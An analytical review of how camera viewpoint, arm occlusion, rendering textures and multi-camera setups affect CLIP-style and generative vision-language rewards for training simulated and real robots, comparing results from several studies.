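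A second test also included random and failed attempts. The model had to pick which of two moments had the higher true reward, and it was right in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the task and camera, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy differed by at most about five percentage points between views of the same task, so the choice of camera mattered much less here than the model's general inability to pick the higher-reward moment.

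The sentences may have contributed to these poor results because they were commands, such as "press the button", and didn't describe how the scene should look at the end. The paper doesn't give the cameras' angles, so we can't tell which movements lay along the line of sight.

The researchers then trained the same model further on 132 expert runs of other Meta-World tasks, filmed from three cameras. With their simplest training method, the correlations rose to 0.82 to 0.95 for the button and 0.77 to 0.88 for the drawer. So the images from all three cameras must have contained usable evidence of progress on these two tasks, even though the original model didn't score them well. For the door, the correlations were still low, from −0.07 to 0.26.

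Averaging the three scores was not safe either. For the button, the mean gave a correlation of −0.56, much closer to that of the worst view than to those of the other two. One likely reason is that the view whose score varies most influences the mean most. Zhou and colleagues found that embeddings from different cameras differ a great deal, so there is little reason to expect their scores to vary on the same scale.

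Tu and colleagues found a similar problem with Robometer, a model that predicts a robot's progress from video. They tested the original model on 30 runs of an arm picking up a cube. Its predictions from the best of five cameras had a correlation of 0.79 with true progress. Averaging them with the predictions from the worst camera lowered this to 0.43, and averaging all five gave 0.50. Adding a second camera removed a blind direction in the Stanford project, but it can also make a good prediction less accurate if the new camera has a poor view.

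In a larger test on four tasks, Tu and colleagues sorted cameras into groups by their horizontal direction. The groups' average scores for ordering the frames of a run differed by less than 0.1 on each task. These small differences don't show that every direction works, because an average over several cameras can hide one very bad position, such as a view in which the arm blocks the cube.

*RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) trains a simulated arm to pick up a cube, using images from six cameras. PE-Core-bigG, a large CLIP-type model from Meta, scores each view, and the training reward is the mean of the six scores. The cameras stand at different points around the table, 0.8 to 1.5 metres from the scene, and look down at angles from 14° to 35°. In one example, the six views of the same instant have clearly different scores.

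Ateş and colleagues write that this mean is smoother than the score from any single view, but their curves compare it with only one of the six cameras, over two episodes. They do not report a success rate for each camera. When they used one sentence for the whole task, training failed with both one camera and six. It succeeded once they split the task into three stages, each with its own sentence. On this task, adding camera directions did not make up for a goal sentence that gave little guidance for most of the movement.

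In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the robot's movement fixed and changed the camera. They tested three earlier reward models trained on videos, none of them a CLIP reward. On Meta-World, turning the camera by 8° changed these models' rewards by 41% to 55%, and shifting its pose changed them by 43% to 60%. The rewards from their own model, which they designed to ignore such changes, still changed by 28% and 24%, respectively.

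These percentages measure how far the reward moved from its original value, not whether it still ranked good states above bad ones, which is what matters to an agent that trains with one fixed camera. Turning a camera in place also leaves its position, and so every line of sight through the scene, unchanged. With a focal length of 300 pixels, an 8° turn just moves the middle of the picture by about 42 pixels. The rewards therefore changed a lot even after a turn that need not hide or reveal any movement.

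### The best direction depends on the task

None of these studies compared cameras by training the same robot arm on the same CLIP reward from each one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, made a similar comparison with a simulated humanoid robot. They used ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that compares text with short videos, and trained a small network to predict from the robot's state which behaviour ViCLIP would score more highly. They added a reward based on this network to the task's ordinary reward. The table shows the average score (maximum 1,000) over three training runs for each of the four fixed cameras and for a random choice among them.

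| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit down (hard version) | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |

To sit down, the robot has to close the gap between itself and the chair, which the two side views (90° and 270°) show most clearly. These views averaged 691, compared with 490 for the other two. The camera's direction hardly mattered for standing, which requires no movement towards anything.

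The running results fit this pattern less well. The cameras at 0° and 180° face each other along the same line, so they have the same blind direction, but their results differed by 264 points. Chance could account for much of this difference, since the results at 0° had a standard deviation of 294 over only three runs, and even the two side views of the sitting task differed by 65 points. The ordinary task reward also contributed to every result, so the table shows how much the view changed the outcome of training, not how well ViCLIP's score would work alone.

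Opposite cameras can also differ because an object is easier to recognize from some sides than from others. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) had CLIP name 3D models of objects from 144 directions each and found that accuracy varied strongly with direction. In simulated rooms, CLIP named objects correctly from a random viewpoint 26.8% of the time on average, and the average gap between a random viewpoint and the best one was 40.2%. A person placing a camera will probably gain less than this, because the best viewpoint is known only after checking the answers. A direction that shows a movement well may also show the object badly. For instance, a camera directly above a mug shows its position on the table, but the mug may look like a plain circle.

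A camera on the robot's wrist moves toward the target with the gripper, so the target grows in the image. How much it grows depends on the ratio of the movement to the remaining distance. Moving 5 cm closer increases an object's width in the image by about 5% from a metre away, but doubles it from 10 cm away. Movement along the line of sight can therefore be the easiest part of the task to detect with a wrist camera, provided the target is in the picture and the gripper does not cover it.

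Two studies of generative models reached opposite conclusions about wrist cameras. In *ROVER* (2025), which estimated progress in recorded videos of manipulation tasks, all the methods performed best with the wrist camera. Fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot gave worse results, probably because the object or the gripper was sometimes hidden. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini to supply rewards during training on ten simple Meta-World tasks. An external camera alone led to more successes than a wrist camera or both together. *SOLE-R1* attributes this to the gripper, which often blocks or dominates the wrist camera's picture.

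The difference between recorded videos and training may help to explain this disagreement. In a recording of a competent robot, the wrist camera soon points at the right object. A robot that is still learning moves more or less at random, so its wrist camera may spend most of an episode pointed at an empty part of the table. An external camera then has the advantage of showing both the robot and its target from the start.

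## How the robot arm, background and textures compete with the object

A camera that shows the whole movement also shows the robot arm, the table and the walls, all drawn in the simulator's style. CLIP turns the entire image into one embedding, so any of these can change the reward, even if they have nothing to do with the task.

With a fixed camera, the background stays the same throughout training. It can reduce the object's weight in the pooling, which shrinks the effect of progress on the score, but it doesn't by itself make one state score higher than another. The arm moves at every step. In the simplified encoder that averages 49 patches, an arm that sweeps across ten patches can shift the average five times as far as a knob that turns within two, if the patch vectors change by similar amounts. Some of that shift is useful, because the arm has to reach the knob, but some of it only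 reflects how the elbow bends. Textures and colours affect how the encoder represents everything in the picture, including the object.

### Finding an open microwave

*Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first tests of CLIP as a judge of robot tasks. The researchers tested their method, ZeST (zero-shot task specification), in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to turn burner knobs and open a microwave, hinged doors and a sliding door. They added varying amounts of random noise to the actions of trained policies to get images of both successful and failed attempts. CLIP then had to pick out the images that showed a completed task.

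The goal could be an image from the same simulated kitchen, a picture from the internet, a hand drawing or a sentence. Cui and colleagues compared it with the camera image in two ways. Their "raw features" compare the current image's embedding with the goal's, as a plain CLIP reward does. Their "delta features" compare two changes:

similarity( current image − first image, goal state − starting state )

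Each term stands for an embedding. To set an open microwave as the goal, a user supplies one picture of an open microwave and one of a closed one. The subtraction cancels much of what the two images share, such as the kitchen cupboards, but not the arm, which has moved since the first image. Delta features worked best for every kind of goal, combined with the cosine for image goals and with straight-line distance for text goals.

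The table shows how many of CLIP's 25 highest-scoring images showed the completed task, when all the images came from attempts at that task.

| Task | Random choice | Same-scene image | Internet image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knob 2 | 4.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Knob 3 | 10.9% | 98% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Right door | 5.3% | 100% | 83.7% | 46% |
| Left door | 5.7% | 91% | 77.0% | 8% |
| Sliding door | 33.4% | 62% | 80.3% | 4% |
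| Microwave | 8.0% | 94% | 92.0% | 1% |
| Average | 11.4% | 90.8% | 60.7% | 9.8% |

These percentages measure how well CLIP finds images, not how often a robot completes a task. An average of 90.8% means about 23 of the 25 images were right.

With text goals, CLIP did slightly worse than random choice, and most of its success came from one door task. On the other five tasks it averaged 2.6%, against 12.6% for random choice. A score unrelated to the goal should do about as well as random choice, so on several tasks the text score seems to have been higher for images of unfinished attempts. The arm's posture could be the reason, but Cui and colleagues did not test this.

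CLIP found the knobs almost perfectly with same-scene goals but rarely with internet pictures. The embeddings must therefore have contained some information about the turned knob, or about the arm's posture beside it, but a picture of a different knob in a different kitchen was rarely enough to detect it. Internet pictures worked much better for the larger doors and the microwave.

When the collection also included attempts at the other tasks, CLIP's average fell to 77% with same-scene images, 37% with internet pictures and 0% with text. The paper's headline result, a nearly 14-fold improvement over random choice, comes from this harder test with internet pictures as goals, so it is not evidence in favour of text.

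Similarity to internet pictures was also a usable reward for learning from recorded attempts. A policy trained with this reward reached 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for a policy that only imitated the recordings.

Cui and colleagues name two limits of their method. The embedding can be sensitive to objects blocking the view, so the arm often has to be removed from the picture. The finished state must also look clearly different from the unfinished one by more than an object's position, so the method suits opening a microwave but not moving a cube from one side of a plate to the other.

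The paper's evidence on the camera itself is only qualitative. For one kind of task, opening the microwave, the similarity score curves differed between viewpoints. In plots for real robots opening two fridge doors, a microwave, a cabinet, an oven and a drawer, the scores changed when the arm blocked the view and when the researchers cropped the images differently. The paper does not report how often a new view or crop gave a worse state a higher score than a better one. Text goals probably have similar problems, but the real-robot plots used only image goals.

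In the microwave task, Cui and colleagues compared the score with the pixel difference between images and found that large differences were not associated with high scores. This suggests that the arm's influence does not depend only on how many pixels it changes.

The researchers also tested CLIP on real, hand-held videos of people opening things, where the camera shakes and hands get in the way. In the easiest version, 47% of CLIP's top 25 images were right, compared with 90% for each of two older image encoders, ResNet50 and MoCo. The shaking and blocked views can't fully explain CLIP's poor result, since the other encoders were tested on the same videos.

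### Taking the arm out of the picture

The arm is easy to remove in a simulator. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the robot transparent in images of three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. They also moved the camera so that the object was near the centre of the image, and started the gripper close to the object. Their method prompts a generative vision-language model to pick which of two images is closer to the goal, then trains a reward model on the answers.

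For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained policies on a CLIP reward with the same edited images. These policies solved only one of the study's seven tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, which involves no robot arm. They failed on all three Meta-World tasks, even though the object was centred and the arm was invisible. The researchers did not repeat the test with the arm visible, so their results don't show whether removing it helped.

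Removing the arm from the image, like cropping tightly, also removes information. Until the gripper touches the drawer, its position has no effect on the reward, so the reward cannot guide it towards the handle. Starting the gripper near the drawer reduces this problem, because even random movements may then hit the drawer. Success with both the edited image and this starting position would therefore not show that a robot could learn the whole task from the reward.

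With a generative model, researchers can also leave the arm in the picture and tell the model when to consider it. For Franka Kitchen, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) prompts the model to compare the object's state first. The model should prefer the image with the gripper closer to the object only if the object's state is the same in both images. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses similar instructions for Meta-World. The model has to judge a door by its angle, ignoring the gripper, and a button by how much of its shaft is still exposed.

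A CLIP reward cannot follow an instruction such as "ignore the gripper", because CLIP only turns the sentence into a vector and compares it with the image. Adding the instruction might even raise the scores of images with a prominent gripper, because the sentence now mentions one.

For real robots, Cui et al. and Wang et al. both suggest inpainting, which uses software to replace the arm in the image with background. But the software has to estimate what is behind the arm, and in a task such as inserting a peg, the arm may hide the part of the scene that shows whether the robot has succeeded.

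*VIEW* (2024) reports inconsistent rewards from WHIRL, an earlier method that uses inpainting to remove both the human demonstrator and the robot from videos before comparing them. The robot sometimes got a high reward for exploring without moving the object, and its learning often settled on a position far from the object. When it did grasp the object, finishing the task added little further reward. WHIRL compares videos with a different kind of model from CLIP, and the test does not separate inpainting errors from comparison errors.

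### New colours for a kneeling robot

Rendering style made a large difference in the best-known test of how the camera and textures affect a CLIP reward. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". They recoloured the robot's body and the background to look more realistic, and swapped the original camera, which moved with the robot, for a fixed one angled slightly down at it.

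They replaced the moving camera because it could make some of their tasks impossible to evaluate. The paper does not explain this further, but one problem is that a camera that moves with the robot hides part of the robot's movement and changes the background instead, so the score can change even when the pose doesn't. In a harsher test, Zhou and colleagues switched between viewpoints every five steps while an expert policy carried out a task, and the raw reward fluctuated drastically.

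The kneeling test gave these success rates:

| | Original textures | New textures |
|---|---|---|
| Original moving camera | 36% | 91% |
| New fixed camera | Not reported | 100% |

Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that the new textures were crucial and that the new camera helped but mattered less. The first claim is well supported, since success rose by 55 percentage points with the new textures and the original camera.

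The second part is less certain because neither the paper nor the project page by Rocamonde and colleagues reports a result for the new camera with the old textures. If the success rate there were 45%, the camera would add 9 points with either set of textures, and the conclusion would be right. But if it were 95%, the new camera alone would have produced most of the improvement, and the new textures would have added only 5 points. The three published results fit both possibilities. The order of the changes also limited the camera's measured effect, because success was already at 91% before the camera changed and could rise by at most 9 points.

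The test covers only one task, and one of the paper's authors judged the results alone. An episode counted as a success if the robot knelt with both knees on the floor for at least half of the time steps. For their main results, the researchers chose the training run with the highest CLIP reward out of four and judged 100 episodes from it. If they did the same here, the 91% and the 100% each come from a single trained policy, so the 9-point difference could be due to chance in training. Chance is less likely to explain the jump from 36% to 91%.

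It is also unclear which part of the new appearance helped, because the body and the background changed together. The robot may have looked more like the pictures in CLIP's training data, or its legs may have stood out better from the floor. Testing the new body on the old background, and the old body on the new one, would have helped separate these explanations.

### When realism matters

The MountainCar experiment from the same paper is a simpler test of textures, because the researchers describe no change of camera. The goal was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". Training failed with the plain drawing, but after the researchers added textures to the mountain and the car, policies reached the top every time for most strengths of the regularization mentioned earlier. However, the reward only had a good slope when the researchers combined the textures with the regularization.

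Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP works better on realistic images because they are closer to its training data. This fits both experiments, but realism isn't always necessary. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, they used the standard drawing, which is equally plain. Their CLIP reward still peaked when the pole was upright, and training succeeded. The pole is large and its angle is easy to see, whereas the car climbs a hill that looks much the same all the way up. Textures may therefore matter most when the plain drawing has few other clues.

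Results from a different model also suggest that a familiar appearance matters. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used S3D, which was trained on short videos of people doing everyday activities, paired with text descriptions. They expected the variety of camera angles, lighting and backgrounds in these videos to make the model insensitive to such differences. On Meta-World, the model's scores generally matched the true reward best when it had the correct task description, and rewards from text helped the robot learn to close a drawer, close a door and press a button.

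Sontakke and colleagues write that text rewards can only work where the simulator's appearance suits the pretrained model. For their Franka Kitchen tasks, they used a demonstration video from the same simulator instead of a sentence. Cui and colleagues similarly found that goal images from the same kitchen worked far better than text. If the goal and the camera image share an unusual appearance, comparing them depends less on whether the model was trained on similar images.

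Training on robot tasks may make a reward less sensitive to changes in appearance. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) tested a trained reward model in darker scenes with random noise in every image. These changes didn't affect success in four of six tasks and somewhat affected it in the other two. Darkening a scene is a milder change than giving the robot and its surroundings new colours, so this result doesn't contradict the kneeling test.

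*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) more directly trains its reward model to ignore irrelevant changes. Its training images include versions with a hand, board or cloth in front of the scene, small background changes, or extra objects. Each altered image keeps the original's progress score, so the model learns that these changes don't count as progress. CLIP's original training didn't teach it to ignore such changes in robot scenes. If a cloth covers half the drawer, CLIP may correctly give the image a lower score because it matches the sentence less well, even though the drawer is as open as before.

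### Why the view seemed to matter in one study and not the other

Cui and colleagues found that scores changed with viewpoint, cropping and occlusion, while Rocamonde and colleagues gained only 9 points from a new camera. The size of the object in the frame may explain much of this difference, but neither study varied it.

In the kneeling test, the object is the robot's whole body, so no separate arm can block the view. The original camera moved with the robot, which should have kept it in the frame at a fairly constant size, so both cameras were probably usable. The small gain from switching cameras therefore does not show how the reward would behave if the humanoid were tiny, half outside the frame or hidden behind something.

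A kitchen knob takes up little of the picture, and the gripper covers it while turning it. A small change of viewpoint can determine whether the knob is visible at all. A microwave door is larger, but the arm still has to reach across the picture to open it. In such scenes, the viewpoint affects both how much of the image the object fills and how much of the object the arm hides.

The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Cui and colleagues mostly scored recorded attempts, comparing changes in embeddings with image goals, while Rocamonde and colleagues trained policies and compared the raw embedding with a sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues also used the largest public CLIP model, and smaller ones failed at kneeling even with the new camera and textures.

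The view still matters when the object is large. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, rendered a modified version of the same humanoid from the front, left and right, and looked for the poses that CLIP-type models scored most highly for a given sentence. Some poses looked acceptable from one side but were clearly wrong from another. In *MVR*, the camera also mattered for a humanoid sitting down, but hardly for one standing. Kneeling may be one of the poses that are easy to recognize from many directions.

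The texture result suggests that the simulator's drawing style may also have contributed to the failure of text goals in the kitchen experiment. CLIP's success there fell from 90.8% with same-scene images to 60.7% with internet pictures, and Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the same-scene images' closer match in appearance. But they never tested text goals in a more realistic kitchen, so the 9.8% success rate with text could reflect the textures, the small or partly hidden objects, the wording, or CLIP's difficulty in telling open from closed.

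## Methods that replace a hand-chosen view

In the studies described so far, a person usually made the view workable by moving the camera, cropping the frame, hiding the arm or recolouring the scene. Other methods try to get a good reward from whatever view is available, but most still need a person to supply something else, such as a second sentence, example images or labelled robot runs.

### Filtering the embedding

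The cheapest method leaves the image and CLIP alone and changes only the final calculation. Goal-baseline regularization, the correction that Rocamonde and colleagues offer, uses a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline is "a humanoid robot". If g, b and s are the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1, the reward is

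R = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine reward, and at α = 1, only the image's position along the line affects the reward.

The effect is easier to see after splitting s into its position c along the line (0 at the baseline, 1 at the goal) and its distance e from the line:

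R = 1 − ½ [ (1 − c)² ‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)² e² ]

For a given pair of sentences, c depends only on the image's similarity to the goal sentence minus its similarity to the baseline, so anything that changes both similarities equally leaves c unchanged. In the reaching example, bending the elbow changed the score by 0.005. If it also changes the similarity to "a robot gripper" by 0.005, full regularization cancels the effect. If it changes that similarity by only 0.002, more than half of the effect remains.

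This calculation can't recover an object that the encoder missed. If a closed drawer and a slightly open one produce the same embedding, they get the same reward. Usually the two embeddings will differ a little, and the projection can make that difference clearer if it lies along the line and the disturbances do not. A crop from the original frame can help more because it adds detail.

For the kneeling humanoid, regularization brought the reward closer to human labels, as measured by the EPIC distance, and it helped small CLIP models most. It is less clear whether regularization helps the robot learn to kneel, because the largest model already reached 100% success without it. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1, so someone has to choose the value, ideally by checking it against labelled states.

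In *MARVL*, Zhou and colleagues apply a similar filter along the line between the image embeddings of the starting state and the goal. They keep the component along this line and shrink the perpendicular component to a fifth of its length. They prove that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared lengths, by a factor of 25. However, the proof treats only the perpendicular component as noise. The arm also moves between the starting image and the goal image, so part of its movement counts as signal. The filter also needs a goal image, which a plain CLIP reward does not.

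### Finding the object automatically

A program can choose the crop automatically. Some object detectors accept text, so the program can give the detector the text "red ball", get back a box around the ball and enlarge that part of the frame. It can also blank out everything outside the box or draw a marker around the object.

An automatic crop has the same drawbacks as a tight or moving crop set by hand. It can also make the reward jump when the detector gets even a single box wrong. Using the first frame's box for the whole episode prevents such jumps, but only works if the object stays inside it.

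Marking a region of the image, unlike cropping to it, keeps the surroundings visible. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi showed that drawing a red circle around part of an image directs CLIP towards that part. *Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the colours unchanged and marks the region in a fourth input channel to the encoder, alongside red, green and blue. Adding the channel required further training on millions of image regions paired with text.

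Neither method gives the object more pixels, so a peg 7 pixels wide is still 7 pixels wide inside a circle. A red circle might also interfere with a goal such as "a robot gripper touching a red ball", because CLIP could respond to the extra red shape.

Neither paper trained a robot on the resulting score. Recognizing the ball better would not be enough for a reward, because a marker that follows the ball looks much the same whether the gripper is 40 cm or 10 cm away. The closest robot example is the heatmap method of Mahmoudieh and colleagues, which used CLIP to locate blocks and hand-written rules for the spatial relations. A person still has to decide what the program should look for.

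### Combining several cameras

Averaging the scores from several cameras avoids the need to pick one, but uninformative views weaken the signal. Suppose that k of n cameras show progress equally well, the others do not show it at all, and every score has independent noise of the same size. The average keeps k/n of the signal and reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so its signal-to-noise ratio is k/√n times that of one good camera.

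If only one of four cameras has a good view, the average has half the signal-to-noise ratio of that camera alone. To match that camera, two of the four need good views, or three of six, the number used in *RMTL*. Real cameras probably do worse, because they all film the same moving arm and so share some of their noise.

In *MVR*, Luo and colleagues film about one episode in nine, each from one of four directions chosen at random, so the method needs no more rendering than a single camera would. Rather than average the scores directly, they train a network to predict ViCLIP's preferences by comparing pairs of episodes, which may be filmed from different directions. This can bias the comparison, since front views often score higher whatever the robot does. However, the network receives only the robot's state, not the camera's direction, so much of this bias should cancel out over many pairs.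 They also train the network to represent two episodes as similar when ViCLIP's embeddings of their videos are similar.

They report that going from one view to four raised the scores for running, sliding and sitting by 96 to 98 points out of 1,000. The single view in this comparison seems to be the 90° camera, because the gains match the differences from its results. Other comparisons look quite different:

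| Task | Gain over the 90° camera | Gain over the best fixed camera | Gain over the average fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 98 | −126 | 73 |
| Slide | 96 | 77 | 109 |
| Sit down (hard version) | 98 | 33 | 166 |

The last column is the most useful for someone who has to place a camera without testing its position first. The random choice beat the average fixed camera on all three tasks, although chance could again explain part of the difference.

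A badly placed camera may be worse than no visual reward. With the task reward alone, the robot scored 512 on sitting and 648 on running. Adding the visual reward from the worst camera gave 452 and 568, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

*MVR* helped less with robot arms. Averaged over ten Meta-World tasks, it succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 44% for the same learning algorithm without a visual reward and 51% with a reward based on *RoboCLIP*. Luo and colleagues suggest that a simpler reward already gives useful guidance on these tasks because they are short and involve a single object.

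A model can process images from two cameras together instead of combining finished scores. Tu and colleagues tested this with *AnyviewMeter*, an adapted version of Robometer. For each part of an image, the model also receives the position and direction of the line of sight in the room. The network can combine information from both images before it predicts the robot's progress.

The table shows the average error on a progress scale from 0 to 1 when one camera was well outside the range of directions used for most of the training and the second stayed in a fixed standard position. The first two columns of results come from a version of Robometer that the researchers trained further on ordinary images, one camera at a time.

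| Task | One camera | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Averaging reduced the error for pushing and peg insertion but slightly increased it for the other two tasks. Joint processing reduced the error for all four. In one stacking run, for example, the arm blocked one camera's view of the cubes while the other camera showed them clearly. A fixed average gives both predictions equal weight, but a joint model can learn to rely on the clear view. Not all of the gain comes from joint processing, because the joint model also had the camera geometry and was trained on pairs of images.

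*AnyviewMeter* improved on averaging by 41% to 69% in simulation, but by about 21% on a real robot with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. It also needs far more preparation than a CLIP reward. It requires calibrated cameras, and in the simulated tests each task had its own model and 420 training runs, 336 of them labelled with true progress.

### Training the encoder to ignore the camera

*MARVL* changes CLIP itself, starting from the finding described earlier that CLIP's embeddings of Meta-World images cluster by viewpoint instead of by task. Zhou and colleagues made 500 training images by moving the robot at random and rendering the resulting scenes from several cameras. They then trained two copies of ViT-B/32's image encoder, a "scene encoder" for the robot and objects and a "view encoder" for the camera.

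A third network, the decoder, redraws images from the two embeddings. Suppose one scene shows the arm above a button and another shows it beside a drawer. The decoder receives the scene embedding from a front view of the button and the view embedding from a left view of the drawer. It has to draw the button scene from the left, and the researchers compare the result with the real rendering. The decoder can do this well only if the scene embedding contains the arrangement of the objects and the view embedding contains the camera's position.

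Other parts of the training penalize the scene encoder when its embeddings of the same scene differ between two cameras, and keep its embeddings close to those of the matching sentences. Training changes only the last four of the encoder's twelve layers and takes about two hours. Zhou and colleagues then discard the view encoder and the decoder. The new scene embeddings cluster by task.

In the test mentioned earlier, which switched cameras every five steps, the fine-tuned encoder's reward stayed consistent and followed the true progress, unlike the original CLIP reward. The test produced only a reward curve, so it does not show whether a policy could learn while the camera keeps changing.

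The researchers trained policies with three different fixed cameras. For pressing a button and opening a drawer, the final success rates were high with every camera. They did not show results for the original CLIP with the same cameras, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed. The agents also received the simulator's state as input and an ordinary reward for completing the task, so the view could affect only the added *MARVL* reward, which had a weight of 0.05.

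The main results cover eight Meta-World tasks with five training runs each, and the paper shows the success rates only as curves. *MARVL* learned faster and succeeded more often than *FuRL* and the other image-text rewards. It matched the simulator's detailed hand-written reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed it on pushing an object and opening a door.

*MARVL* also splits tasks into stages and filters the embeddings, so these results do not measure the encoder alone. Performance fell when Zhou and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned encoder with the original and kept the rest of the method. It fell severely in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot arm and visual style, where the fine-tuned encoder still worked well. The 500 training images came only from Meta-World, so this is good evidence that the encoder learned more than the look of one simulator.

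*MARVL* also sets a score threshold automatically for each new camera, which avoids the problem of reusing one camera's threshold for another. It collects scores during the first 10,000 steps of training and sets the threshold at their 97th percentile. It then applies a steep curve, so that a score 0.03 above the threshold becomes about 0.95 and a score 0.03 below becomes about 0.05.

*MARVL* is no longer zero-shot, because its encoder was trained on images from the robot's simulator. It also needs a description and a goal image for each stage of a task. Zhou and colleagues collected the goal images by hand for their main experiments, but a language model and an image generator could produce the stages and images instead. Policies trained with the generated goals learned faster, but their results varied more.

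In *DiTaR*, Li and colleagues try to separate the task from the view without filming each scene from several cameras. They first train a model to predict the rest of a video from its starting frames, a description of the task and a small additional vector. Because the description already covers the task, this vector should mostly hold other information, such as lighting and camera position. They then replace the description in the prediction step with a second vector, learned using only the video and the first vector. They base the reward on this second vector.

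Nothing forces all the information about the camera into the first vector. *DiTaR*'s rewards still changed by about a quarter when the camera turned or moved, roughly half as much as those of the other models tested. Policies trained with *DiTaR* succeeded in 94% of attempts on twelve Meta-World tasks, compared with 57% without a learned reward. Two other video-based rewards lowered success to 40% and 13%. These averages do not compare results across cameras, so they can't show how much of *DiTaR*'s advantage comes from ignoring the view.

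### Larger CLIP models

In 2023, the size of the model seemed to offer a simpler solution. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the kneeling humanoid with four CLIP models, using two training runs for each:

| CLIP model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 100% |

The reward's EPIC distance from human labels fell fairly steadily as the models grew, so the sudden jump probably came from the training process, which succeeds only once the reward is good enough. The models also differed in more than size. RN50, OpenAI's original model, has a different type of image encoder and different training data from the other three, which came from OpenCLIP.

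Rocamonde and colleagues concluded that CLIP rewards are remarkably robust if the model is large enough, but their other tasks suggest a limit. With the largest model, the humanoid also learned to do the splits and sit in a lotus position, but it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of episodes and never crossed its arms. The two arm poses look much like ordinary standing except for the arms, which take up a small part of the picture. The researchers did not vary the camera and the model size together, so they could not tell whether a larger model can work with a less carefully chosen view.

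Baumli and colleagues also found that CLIP models with more parameters, from 200 million to 1.4 billion, gave more accurate rewards and led to better policies. One of their test environments was Playhouse, a simulated home that the agent sees from its own position. The agent can walk up to an object, so nobody has to place a camera close to it. In the easiest group of tasks, the agent had to find an object and get as close as possible, which also makes the object large in the image. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models would help when a fixed camera films a small object from across the room.

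### Generative and robot-trained models

Many newer reward models are generative, and some are trained on large collections of robot videos. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the generative model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples, each with a video, a task description and a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the available videos showed robots succeeding, so they created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

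They then compared 22 models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. GPT-5 averaged 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, averaged 0.91.

RoboReward also worked as a reward on a real robot. After training with it, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. On the same tasks, rewards from a person led to 75% and 90%, and rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 led to 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The Gemini model made some errors that a better view might not have prevented. It gave the highest score to a run that left the drawer closed, and to one in which the gripper was still clearly holding the monkey above the towel.

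The RoboReward benchmark contains many views, but it doesn't vary the view of the same episode. Of the test examples, 1,412 come from datasets with external cameras, 419 from datasets filmed from the robot's own viewpoint and 1,000 from a mixed collection. The datasets also differ in their tasks and scenes, and often in the robot used. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset with external cameras and 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.40 and 1.39 on two datasets filmed from the robot's viewpoint. Because errors differ this much within one type of view, the benchmark cannot show how moving the camera would change a model's score.

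In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) also found that a good benchmark result did not carry over to a new setting. Policies trained with RoboReward on four Meta-World tasks had essentially no success, while policies trained on the true reward peaked at around 60% to 80%. The simulator's appearance may be one reason, since RoboReward's training videos show real robots. The policies also received a reward only at the end of each episode, which makes any error in that reward more harmful.

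Demo2Reward leaves the generative model unchanged and improves its instruction. A second model proposes new wordings and tests them on clips from a few demonstrations in which a person has marked success. In a task where the robot picks up a can and places it in a bin, the model with the original instruction wrongly classified 26% of the clips in which the robot had not finished as successes. The best new instruction reduced this to zero, but it also lowered the share of real successes the model recognized from 100% to 69%. On the Meta-World tasks, the optimized instructions raised the success rate by up to 40 percentage points compared with the same model using the original wording.

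These instructions can become tied to the camera view. One called a blue stick red because the stick's position in the gripper made it look red to the model. That description might no longer help from another angle. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their method could overfit if the visual conditions change, and suggest using demonstrations from several cameras. Their experiments compared rewards and learning algorithms, not camera positions.

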